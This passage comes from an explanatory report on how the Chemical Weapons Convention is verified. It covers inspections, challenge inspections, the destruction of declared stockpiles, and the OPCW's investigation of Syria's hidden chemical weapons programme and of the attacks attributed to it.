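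Sampling is the most direct check and the rarest. Under the Convention, it "shall" take place at Schedule 2 sites and "may" take place at the others. Inspectors use it only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 plants, according to the UK National Authority. Two extra inspectors come with the instruments. Site staff take the samples while the team watches, and the analysis is normally done on site, in about 20 square metres of laboratory space. Samples may go to an outside laboratory approved by the OPCW only if on-site analysis proves impossible. Two British inspections of organic chemical plants included sampling, one in 2024 and one in 2025.

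The team writes a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company and the officials check the draft for errors and business secrets, and agree how confidential it should be. The inspectors then erase their computers before leaving, except for anything the company lets them keep. The final report usually follows in about two weeks.

### Protecting trade secrets

The owners of the ink factory may worry more about a rival learning their recipe than about mustard gas. Managed access lets them protect it by removing unrelated papers from an office, covering equipment that has nothing to do with thiodiglycol, and logging off computers. Where a building contains many sensitive things, they can offer random selective access, under which the inspectors choose, for example, one filing cabinet out of a row to open. The company does not know beforehand which one they will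 choose, so it can't safely hide anything in any of them, and the inspectors learn something about the whole row from the one they open.

Information that leaves the site has legal protection. OPCW staff may see commercially sensitive material only if their work requires it. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure is a crime under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

Under managed access, a company must still show that it is following the rules. If it keeps something covered, it has to satisfy the inspectors another way, and the British guide warns that firms that routinely use these techniques will arouse suspicion and face more questions. The arrangement works well at a plant that follows the rules and has a few trade secrets to protect. It is weak when the host government is the suspect, because the government then decides what to cover, and the inspectors can only record that they were not satisfied.

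### What inspectors find

Inspectors mostly find mistakes. The UK National Authority describes three grades of problem that an inspection report can contain. The mildest, "gather further information", covers errors such as a wrong address, owner or number of plants. These errors are common, especially on first visits.

An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. It can be a plant that should have been declared but wasn't, a scheduled chemical that the site handled but left off its forms, or badly wrong production figures. The government then has to correct and resubmit the declaration. These findings usually come from Schedule 2 and 3 sites. The guide describes their number worldwide as relatively low but gives no count.

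The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which inspectors record when missing records prevent them from closing the mass balance, or when they could not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 production. It is very rare, and it embarrasses the whole country because every other member state may read it as a sign of non-compliance. A British company that caused one by failing to keep records or refusing access could be prosecuted. All five inspections in Britain in 2025 ended without an unresolved issue.

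None of these grades describes the discovery of a weapons programme. We would expect that if the industry were honest, but also if cheats kept their work away from declared plants. So the record is good evidence that inspectors catch careless paperwork, including some undeclared activity, but weak evidence about deliberate cheating.

The OPCW can check trade records without visiting a site. Each state reports how much of every Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from each country, so the exporter's and importer's figures should match. If one government reports sending 40 tonnes and the other reports receiving 25, the OPCW can ask why, though such a gap seldom proves wrongdoing. A cargo may leave in December and arrive in January, and so be counted in different years. Governments also differ in what they count. Britain includes the smallest quantities, while others may leave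 them out, and the rules exempt many weak mixtures. The check doesn't cover countries outside the convention, which file no declarations. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them, and may send them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a certificate that names the end users and rules out weapons use or resale.

### The sites nobody declares

The inspections described so far depend on a government telling the OPCW that a site exists. A routine inspection team may ask to see other parts of a declared plant, but it has no right to visit an undeclared building nearby. A state that wanted to make nerve agent would probably use an undeclared site, such as an army base or a disused factory, rather than a plant where inspectors might turn up.

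Some sites can lawfully go undeclared. A firm that buys 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical but makes none does not have to declare a Schedule 3 site, because that threshold counts only production. Chlorine plants are outside the system altogether, because chlorine is neither a scheduled nor an organic chemical. But a government that wants to cheat does not need these gaps, because it can simply leave sites undeclared, as Syria's former rulers did. According to the OPCW (2026), more than 100 locations may have been involved in their chemical weapons programme, and OPCW staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

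### The challenge inspection

Any member that suspects another of violating the convention can request a challenge inspection of any place on that state's territory, declared or not. The request must identify the site as precisely as possible, ideally with coordinates to the nearest second, and set out the suspicion and the information behind it. The accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members decline to block it. If inspections required a majority in favour, any well-connected state could gather enough allies to prevent one.

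The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the timetable for an undeclared site, counted here in hours from the team's landing:

- Twelve hours before landing, at the latest, the Director-General tells the accused state which site it is.
- By hour 12 the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- By hour 24 it must accept the boundary that the accuser drew or propose one of its own, which has to enclose the whole of the original.
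- By hour 36 it must have brought the inspectors to the edge of the site. They can now watch the exits, search departing vehicles under managed access, and sample the air and soil along the perimeter.
- By hour 108 at the latest it must let them in.

The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The first steps are faster at declared Schedule 1, 2 and 3 plants, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of no more than three hours. The 24-hour limit does not apply to other chemical production facilities, even though governments declare them too.

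In the slowest case, the government has 120 hours between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in, the same notice that an ordinary organic chemical plant gets before a routine visit. At the suspected site, though, inspectors are outside the fence for most of that time and can stop a lorry carrying a reactor. They may not search people on foot or in their own cars, so documents and small samples could still get out.

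Managed access applies here too. The accused state may protect national security and respect its constitutional limits on searches, and it negotiates access to each building with the inspectors. If it closes an area, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in another way, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation. The inspectors cannot force their way in, but their report assesses how far the state cooperated, and that assessment may be the most damaging part if they find nothing.

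### Why nobody has asked for one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though some have accused others of breaking the convention. The United States has accused Russia and Iran, among others, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

A state that requests a challenge inspection must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or the capabilities of a satellite. It must also know exactly where to look, since inspectors get one site and a few days. The worst outcome is that they find nothing. A competent cheat has a fair chance of arranging this, given several days' warning and a say over what inspectors see, and would then have an official report to that effect. The accused state could also respond by requesting an inspection of a military site that the accuser wants to keep closed. The fear of finding nothing is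 probably the strongest deterrent. Because it grows with the skill of the cheat, it makes states least willing to request inspections of the states that most need checking.

Governments use milder methods. Article IX urges them to try consultation first, and a state must answer a formal request for clarification within ten days, whether it comes directly from another government or through the Executive Council. In October 2021, 45 states used this route to question Russia about the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny. A state that believes it has been attacked can invite OPCW experts for a technical assistance visit to collect samples and identify the chemical, as Britain did after the Salisbury attack in 2018. The OPCW also set up special teams for Syria. Each of these methods has produced useful evidence, but none lets inspectors into a suspect building against the host government's wishes.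 A technical assistance visit, for example, goes to the country that requests it, which is normally the victim.

Some see the lack of requests as a sign of success, because challenge inspections are meant to deter cheating. Any of the 192 other members could have inspectors sent to a secret plant, and the government hiding it would have only hours to find the 31 votes needed to stop them. A government that considered such a plant and dropped the idea would leave no record of it. The OPCW holds exercises to keep its staff ready, and Britain and other members have hosted practice inspections.

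Others think the provision has no practical force, and Syria is their best evidence. Syria joined the convention in 2013. The OPCW was never able to confirm that its declaration was complete, and in several cases identified its armed forces as having used chemical weapons while it was a member, yet no member asked for a challenge inspection. Special teams were already working in Syria under other mandates, so a formal challenge would arguably have added little. That explains the governments' choice, but it does not make the threat of a challenge inspection more credible. Deterrence depends on a potential cheat expecting somebody to act, and the Syrian case suggests that even strong suspicion leads to questions and negotiated visits instead.

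The sceptics' case is stronger, though the provision may still deter a government that has few allies and is unwilling to bluff. Disuse also makes the right harder to use. After almost thirty years without a request, the first would look extraordinarily hostile, and the inspectors would be carrying out a procedure they had only rehearsed.

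## How were the declared stockpiles destroyed, and what does "zero" cover?

Workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical weapon, an American M55 rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) announced the same day that its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared.

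Eight states declared stockpiles, according to India's national authority, NACWC. One of them asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, and most observers believe it was South Korea.

| State | Declared stockpile (tonnes) | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | about 16 | July 2007 |
| South Korea (unconfirmed) | part of a remainder of about 2,500 | 2008 |
| India | part of the same remainder | 2009 |
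| Syria | more than 1,300 | January 2016 |
| Russia | about 39,900 | September 2017 |
| Libya | part of the same remainder | January 2018 |
| Iraq | part of the same remainder | March 2018 |
| United States | about 28,600 | July 2023 |

The table's Russian and American figures are based on NZ Herald, which reported 44,000 tons for Russia and 31,500 for the United States. Together these exceed the world total, so they are almost certainly short tons of 907 kg, and the table converts them to tonnes. SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* gives a rounder 30,000 tonnes for the United States. The remainder of 2,500 tonnes is the OPCW's total minus the other four states, and could be off by about a thousand. Either way, Russia and the United States held about 95 percent of everything declared.

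### Counting, sealing and watching

Inspectors have much stronger rights at a weapons depot than at a chemical plant. They get "unimpeded access" to every part of it and choose which items to examine. The rules are in a part of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*. The process runs as follows:

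1. The state declares each depot's coordinates, with a map of its bunkers, and lists every type of munition, the number of each, and the chemical and weight of the fill. From then on, nothing may leave the depot except for destruction.
2. Inspectors promptly visit and count. They can seal the stocks while they work, so that nobody can move shells from a bunker they haven't counted to one they have.
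3. They put tamper-evident tags on munitions of their choice and sample the contents before destruction ends. Without this step, a state could hand over shells full of water and keep the agent.
4. Until the depot is empty, instruments monitor it and inspectors return at times the state cannot predict, with 48 hours' notice.
5. The state gives at least four hours' written notice before each shipment leaves for the destruction plant, and inspectors check the load against the inventory when it arrives.
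6. Inspectors may stay at the plant throughout the active phase of destruction. They follow the weapons from the holding area through the process, monitor the analysis of samples, and check the end product and the mutilated metal parts.
7. After each period, the OPCW confirms the quantity that the state says it has destroyed.

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections.

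The treaty defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for weapons. Walker takes a practical view of "essentially" in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*. Someone could in theory recover the arsenic from destroyed lewisite, a blister agent, but starting afresh would be easier. Scrap steel from an old shell can also be made into a new shell.

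### Burning and neutralising

States may choose how to destroy their chemical weapons, but they may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Two processes destroyed most of the tonnage.

In incineration, machines drain the agent from the munition and burn it at high temperature. The explosives and metal casings go through separate furnaces, and scrubbers and filters clean the exhaust. The United States used this method at most of its sites.

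In neutralisation, workers mix the agent with hot water or a caustic solution, which breaks the molecules apart. This leaves a large volume of liquid that is much less toxic but still needs treatment. With mustard agent, the liquid contains thiodiglycol, a mustard precursor, so a second stage must destroy it. The American plant at Pueblo, Colorado, used bacteria for this. Russia relied mainly on neutralisation.

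### Why it took until 2023

The treaty gave possessor states ten years from April 1997 to destroy their chemical weapons. For weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, it also required them to destroy 1 percent within three years, 20 percent within five and 45 percent within seven. The negotiators wanted the arsenals to shrink together, so that neither superpower would disarm while the other waited. A state could ask for an extension, but "in no case" beyond 15 years, which made 29 April 2012 the final deadline.

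Albania had only about 16 tons to destroy and had help from Greece, Italy, Switzerland and the United States, but it still finished more than two months after the deadline, according to StrategyPage (2007). NACWC says India finished well ahead of the OPCW's schedule. This must mean an extended deadline, since India finished in 2009, two years after the original one.

Libya, Russia and the United States also missed the 2012 limit. Members had expected this, and in December 2011 they adopted a decision that required regular reports on the remaining stocks, such as OPCW's *Overall Progress with Respect to the Destruction of the Remaining Chemical Weapons* (2020). According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017), Russia's deadline eventually moved to 2020 and the American one to 2023. Russia finished destroying its stockpile about three years early. The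 United States finished twelve weeks before its deadline, which a Defense Department statement in Israel National News gives as 30 September 2023.

Russia's main problem was money. Its first destruction plant opened at the end of 2002, by which time Russia should have destroyed a fifth of its stockpile. Foreign governments paid for part of the programme. According to SIPRI, Germany and environmental groups such as Green Cross Russia helped with risk assessment and public outreach around the seven storage sites.

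In the United States, opposition from people living near the depots caused much of the delay. Federal law kept the Army from moving the weapons between states, so it had to destroy them where they were stored, and residents worried about emissions from the incinerators. In the 1990s Congress told the Pentagon to look for alternatives to incineration. Pueblo and Blue Grass used neutralisation, and began destroying weapons only in 2015 and 2019 respectively. The M55 rockets at Blue Grass were also hard to take apart because each contained nerve agent, explosive and propellant.

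The United States took more than 30 years to destroy its stockpile, according to a US government editorial from VOA. Estimates put the cost at about 40 billion dollars, or 1.4 million dollars a tonne. In the mid-1980s the Army had expected to spend less than 2 billion dollars.

Members were probably right to tolerate the delays. The remaining weapons sat in known bunkers under international monitoring, and a rushed programme could have killed workers or people living nearby. But the treaty's firmest deadline proved negotiable when the two largest possessors could not meet it.

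### Factories left standing

The convention also covers the factories that made the weapons, including any that had operated since 1946. According to the United Nations, fourteen states declared 97 of them, and by the end of 2018 thirteen states had demolished 74 and five had converted the other 23 to civilian use.

OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* sets out the rules. The state first closes the plant by disconnecting equipment, blocking pipes and cutting road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors install seals and may return up to four times a year. If the state chooses to demolish the plant, it must physically destroy all equipment and buildings covered by the treaty's definition of a weapons factory, including standard ones that any chemical company could use.

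A state that wants to keep a plant must justify the request and explain how it will prevent a standby weapons capability. If the Conference of the States Parties approves, the state destroys all the specialised equipment and removes whatever distinguishes the buildings from ordinary chemical works. A converted plant may not make, process or use any Schedule 1 or 2 chemical, so the ink factory that buys thiodiglycol could not move into one. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the Executive Council agrees that this poses no risk.

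The convention originally allowed states to convert weapons plants to civilian use only during its first six years. Members later added a paragraph for states that joined after that, because Libya wanted to turn its plant at Rabta into a medicines factory.

For ten years after conversion, inspectors may enter the plant at any time, see everything and take samples. The treaty lets the Executive Council decide on later checks. Walker recalls that Russia objected to any further measures, while other members wanted modest ones. Under a 2012 compromise, each plant gets at least one more inspection and then five years of monitoring. A plant that completed its conversion in 2018 would leave this system in about 2033 and then face only the routine checks that apply to any other chemical plant.

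These 23 plants are the clearest example of latent capacity that the treaty deliberately leaves in place. A converted plant has no specialised equipment, but it keeps its site, its utilities and perhaps some staff who remember the old work. The negotiators accepted this because demolition would have deprived poorer states of useful factories, and because a determined government could build a new plant anyway. The arrangement depends on continued inspections, which need funding. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported in November that the organisation would pause operational activities because members had not paid about 20 million euros, a quarter of its budget.

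### Weapons outside the total

The 72,304 tonnes covers only declared stockpiles. It excludes the tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that each state may hold for permitted purposes. It also excludes weapons that a state buried on its own territory before 1977 and left there, or dumped at sea before 1985, because the treaty lets states leave these undeclared. After the Second World War the Allies sank large quantities of captured German gas shells in the Baltic and nearby waters, and no government has to recover them.

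The treaty requires states to declare and destroy "old" chemical weapons, though under lighter rules than those for stockpiles. Old weapons are those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that are too decayed to use. Inspectors borrowed criteria from a few member states to judge whether a shell is still usable.

Abandoned weapons are the biggest unfinished task. Japan's army buried or dumped chemical shells across China as it retreated in 1945, and the convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them, originally by 2007. By 31 August 2023 Japan had destroyed 78,092 of 105,234 declared items, or 74 percent, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023).

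That percentage overstates the progress because it leaves out shells that are still buried. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) cites Japanese Cabinet Office figures showing that Japan had recovered more than 118,000 items and destroyed 88,000 by the end of 2023. It adds that more than 100,000 are thought to be still buried. If those are included, Japan had destroyed only about 40 percent of the total.

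Japan plans to finish destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China by the end of November 2027. To meet that deadline, it would have had to destroy about 130,000 items in under four years, after destroying 88,000 in the 24 years since work began in 2000. It looks unlikely to finish on time. Chinese officials, quoted in Global Times (2026), say that Japan has already missed four deadlines and cut this year's budget for the work by 22 percent. China has political reasons to press this complaint while its relations with Japan are poor, but Japan's own figures support it.

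Disposing of abandoned chemical weapons is also dangerous. On 26 May 2026, shells ruptured at a site in Jilin province and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to Anadolu's *Japanese nationals injured during disposal of abandoned chemical weapons in China* (2026). Chinese documents list more than 120 sites and thousands of casualties since the war.

### Correct is not the same as complete

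The last omission is anything that a state hid. Under the treaty, inspectors visit weapons depots to confirm the "accuracy" of declarations. They can check whether everything in a declaration is true much more easily than whether anything is missing from it.

Suppose a state declares 10,000 shells of nerve agent but has secretly filled a tenth of them with water. If inspectors sample n shells at random, their chance of finding at least one dummy is 1 − 0.9^n, which is about 96 percent for 30 shells. If only one shell in twenty is a dummy, they need about 60 samples for a similar chance. This works because the inspectors have access to every declared shell and choose which to open.

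No amount of sampling at that depot would reveal another 500 shells in a tunnel 200 km away. The OPCW would still report 100 percent destruction, because the hidden shells were never part of the total. To test for completeness, investigators have to reconstruct the history of the whole programme:

agent made = agent used + agent lost or tested + agent destroyed + agent still held

If factory records suggest that a state made 900 tonnes, and it can account for only 850, the missing 50 might be in a hidden store, or might never have been made because the factory ran below capacity or a clerk wrote down a target instead of the output. To find out, investigators need documents, interviews with former staff, samples from disused buildings or intelligence from other governments.

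Gaps in the accounting can mislead in both directions. United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of agent but could not account for everything, partly because Iraqi officials had secretly destroyed some weapons without proper records. Several governments treated the gaps as evidence of hidden stocks. After the American-led invasion in 2003, searchers found old, leftover munitions but no stockpile.

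Doubts about completeness extend beyond Syria. The Salisbury poisoning came less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, and AFP's 2023 report on the American milestone, carried by SpaceWar, noted that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. But Syria is the case with the most evidence. In January 2016, the OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 more munitions from the old programme were destroyed in August 2026.

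## How did Syria keep a hidden programme, and how was it found?

Syria worked on chemical weapons for more than forty years and for most of that time denied it. Days after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, Arias (2024) recalled in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias* that Syria had formally told a UN Security Council committee that it had no chemical weapons. In September 2013 Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of them. Other countries destroyed nearly all of that, but Syrian forces kept using sarin and chlorine for years afterwards.

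### Ghouta and the threat of air strikes

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin landed in Ghouta, a rebel-held belt of suburbs outside Damascus. UN News (2025) puts the reported deaths above 1,000, including hundreds of children, while *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an estimate of 1,400. A United Nations team already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations reached the area within a week. The inspectors collected soil, rocket fragments and survivors' blood, and in September they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin.

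The UN inspectors' mandate covered whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. Syria and its ally Russia blamed the rebels. Ghouta was the deadliest chemical attack of the war, but it is not among the twelve that international investigators had attributed by the end of 2024, because the bodies with power to name a culprit were set up later and investigated later attacks.

The United States prepared air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Arab News' *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* reports that Syria agreed because it wanted to avoid being bombed and was under pressure from both powers. Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September 2013.

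Two weeks later the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council, in Resolution 2118, set the terms. OPCW staff received "immediate and unfettered access" to any place in Syria, a stronger right than a challenge inspection gives and, on paper, the strictest inspection any member of the convention has faced. The Security Council warned that it would act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria broke the rules.

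### Shipping out 1,300 tonnes

Inspectors began work in October 2013. They first watched Syrian staff wreck the equipment for mixing agents and filling munitions, so that the declared sites could not produce new weapons before the chemicals were removed.

The chemicals were harder to deal with, because nobody wanted to build a destruction plant during a war and the convention forbids moving chemical weapons to another country. Resolution 2118 made an exception to that ban. Syrian convoys drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. The last load left in June 2014. That summer the crew of the *Cape Ray*, an American ship with two neutralisation units on board, treated about 600 tonnes of mustard agent and sarin precursor in the Mediterranean. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest, and the work ended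 in January 2016.

Syria also declared 27 production facilities, some of them underground. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27, according to its 152nd monthly report on the country, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

*Assad's chemical legacy* (2026), an analysis on the Polish defence site Defence24, argues that the operation eased international pressure on Syria without producing full transparency. That criticism is fair, but air strikes would probably have left most of the 1,300 tonnes in place, in a country where the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIL) soon overran army bases.

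### A declaration that kept changing

Syria's first declaration did not match what inspectors saw. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, which could ask for documents, interview officials and scientists, visit sites and take samples. The team looked for contradictions. For example, if Syria declared that a laboratory had never handled nerve agent, but a swab from its wall contained a breakdown product of one, the team asked Syria to explain the result.

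Syria usually answered with a new explanation or a new declaration. An early amendment added a plant for making ricin, a toxin from castor beans. By the end, Assad's government had amended its declaration 20 times, according to UN News, and had still not satisfied the inspectors.

The team sorted the contradictions into 26 issues. By May 2026, the OPCW had counted 7 as resolved, and the other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agent and munitions. Arias distinguished weapons Syria may never have declared from weapons it declared but whose fate nobody could verify.

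Assad's government made records and witnesses hard to reach. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), a blog post, reports that Syria took until August to answer a May request for consultations, then refused a visa to a person Arias identified as one of the team's lead experts. The OPCW cut its presence and spending in Syria by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2023, and since 2022 it had kept no permanent staff there. The right to go anywhere at once was therefore of little practical use, because inspectors still needed visas and safe roads, and had to know where to go.

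The Syrian army had much less to hide when it used chlorine, which no state has to declare. Its crews needed only ordinary industrial cylinders and a helicopter to drop them from, so destroying the declared stockpile did nothing to stop these attacks.

### From whether to who

Reports of chlorine attacks in the spring of 2014 led the OPCW to create a Fact-Finding Mission. Like the UN team at Ghouta, the mission could establish whether a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, but not who had used it. Its staff often interviewed casualties and doctors in neighbouring countries because the towns under attack were too dangerous to visit. In May 2014 armed men attacked one of its convoys. Arias told the Security Council in 2021 that the mission had looked into 77 allegations and found that chemical weapons were used, or likely used, in 17 of them.

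In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body of the UN and the OPCW, to identify who had carried out the attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission confirmed. The Mechanism blamed Syrian forces for four attacks and ISIL for two. Russia turned against it as the findings mounted. In October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate, two days before the Mechanism reported on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia cast two more vetoes in November, and the Mechanism closed.

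The convention's members then bypassed the Security Council. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW to name perpetrators in cases that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not decided. Russia argued that the convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame and that members could not add that power by majority vote. Supporters cited the article that lets the Conference take measures to ensure compliance. Assad's government never let the team into Syria.

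Arias gave the totals for the two attributing bodies in December 2024 as nine attacks by Syrian forces and three by ISIL.

| Date | Place | Agent | Named user | Finding by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
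| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Sulfur mustard | ISIL | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Sulfur mustard | ISIL | Investigation and Identification Team |
| September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Sulfur mustard | ISIL | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian forces | Investigation and Identification Team |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Investigation and Identification Team |
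| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian forces | Investigation and Identification Team |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Syrian forces | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Investigation and Identification Team |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian forces | Investigation and Identification Team |

The Investigation and Identification Team had added a seventh case to its own list by January 2026, according to Defence24. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is enough to start a criminal case but not to convict.

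### Sarin, bomb parts and flight records

The sarin gave investigators their strongest evidence. Syria's army made it shortly before use by mixing a precursor called DF with isopropanol, an alcohol. The reaction gives off hydrogen fluoride, an acid that attacks metal, so Syrian chemists added hexamine, a common industrial compound, to absorb it. Samples from Khan Shaykhun contained sarin, hexamine and an unusual impurity left by one particular way of making DF. The OPCW could compare these samples with Syria's own DF, which inspectors had sampled when Syria gave up its declared stock. The Joint Investigative Mechanism concluded that the DF used in the sarin had most likely come from that stock, which would mean Syria had not surrendered all of it.

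Sceptics objected that hexamine is also used to make explosives. That is true, so hexamine alone proves little, but its use in explosives does not explain the impurity in the precursor.

At Ltamenah, the Investigation and Identification Team matched metal fragments to the M4000, a Syrian aerial bomb designed for chemical agents, and traced the aircraft to Shayrat air base. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, Abdulghany (2026), the head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, stresses that the team named the military force behind particular attacks as well as confirming that a chemical was present. Chlorine leaves less distinctive traces, so for chlorine attacks investigators relied more on the cylinders, the damage they caused, medical records, and witnesses who had heard or seen helicopters. Because Syria's rebels had no aircraft,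 proof that a weapon had been dropped from the air was close to proof that government forces had dropped it.

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* notes that Syria and Russia denied chemical weapons use throughout. They argued that investigators worked from a distance, accepted samples from people on the rebel side and could not rule out tampering. The Joint Investigative Mechanism did reach its verdict on Khan Shaykhun without visiting the town, but samples that Assad's own government collected there and gave to the OPCW also contained sarin. Russia then had to claim that somebody had set off the sarin on the ground.

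### The dispute over Douma

The attack at Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta, is the most contested case. On 7 April 2018 gas killed dozens of people in an apartment block. Rescuers found a yellow industrial cylinder over a hole in the block's roof and another on a bed in a nearby building. Government forces took the town soon afterwards, and OPCW inspectors reached the site two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

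Russia claimed that rescue workers had staged the scene, and brought witnesses to The Hague who denied that there had been a chemical attack. More serious objections came from inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, according to an assessment leaked in May 2019. WikiLeaks later published messages from a second inspector, who complained that an edited draft of the interim report overstated the evidence, because the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds. Some toxicologists whom the OPCW consulted also doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' heavy foaming and apparently sudden collapse.

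Arias ordered an inquiry into the leaks and published its findings in February 2020. He replied that Henderson had not been part of the mission and had played only a minor supporting role. The second inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Three outside experts, working separately, had then judged that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

The Investigation and Identification Team re-examined the case and reported in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and counted 43 named dead. It drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements and computer models of the impacts and of the gas spreading through the building. Chlorine pouring through the roof could have reached concentrations that kill within minutes. The team also examined the possibility that the scene was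 staged and found no solid evidence for it.

The critics were right that outsiders should not have had to learn of the disagreement from leaks. The OPCW could have published the dissenting arguments with its answers. The second investigation answers the critics' main objections, but nobody can now re-examine the cylinders, which would be the most useful test. OPCW staff had sealed them in containers and told Syria not to move them without written consent. In 2021 Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed them, at a site 60 km from where, according to Al-Bab, they were supposed to be. Rejecting the Douma finding would still leave eight other attacks by Syrian forces, three of them with sarin.

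### What it cost Syria

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had promised consequences, but it never imposed any. In February 2017, after the Joint Investigative Mechanism first blamed Syrian forces, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution imposing sanctions. Three days after the 2018 Douma attack, Russia vetoed a proposal for a new investigative body to replace the Mechanism. The United States launched missiles at Shayrat air base in 2017 after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after Douma. The Council authorised none of these strikes.

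That left the OPCW's own penalties. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, to declare every chemical weapon it still held, and to settle the outstanding issues in its declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes suspend Syria's rights*. Russia, China and Iran voted against. It was the first time the organisation had punished a member in this way, Newsday (2026) reported.

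The penalty was mild. Syria could no longer vote, sit on the Executive Council or hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies, but it could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its obligations. Assad's government made no concessions to regain its vote.

### Inspectors return

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Israel bombed Syrian military sites within days, and its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the targets included leftover chemical weapons, which Israel had struck to keep extremists from seizing them. Arias warned that air strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence. The OPCW reminded Syria's embassy that the change of government did not cancel the country's obligations.

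The new authorities accepted them. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams began visiting sites the following month. They had to check the 26 declared locations and more than 100 suspected ones. The suspected sites ranged from army bases to laboratories and offices, and the information on them was often only a lead.

In September 2025 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that samples from one site contained evidence of nerve agent (United Nations, *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*). Inspectors also took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories identified one chemical warfare agent and later a second. Syrian officials handed over boxes of papers, and former weapons scientists gave interviews. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that it had begun a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions,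 which the 2013 declaration should already have listed.

Some evidence disappeared even under a cooperative government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo after someone had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. War in the region forced OPCW staff to leave Syria on 17 March 2026, and they returned in the spring.

### The bombs of May 2026

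In early May 2026, a team set out for several undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria. By the end of the month, the OPCW had reported dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syrian specialists had searched alongside the inspectors for months, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*.

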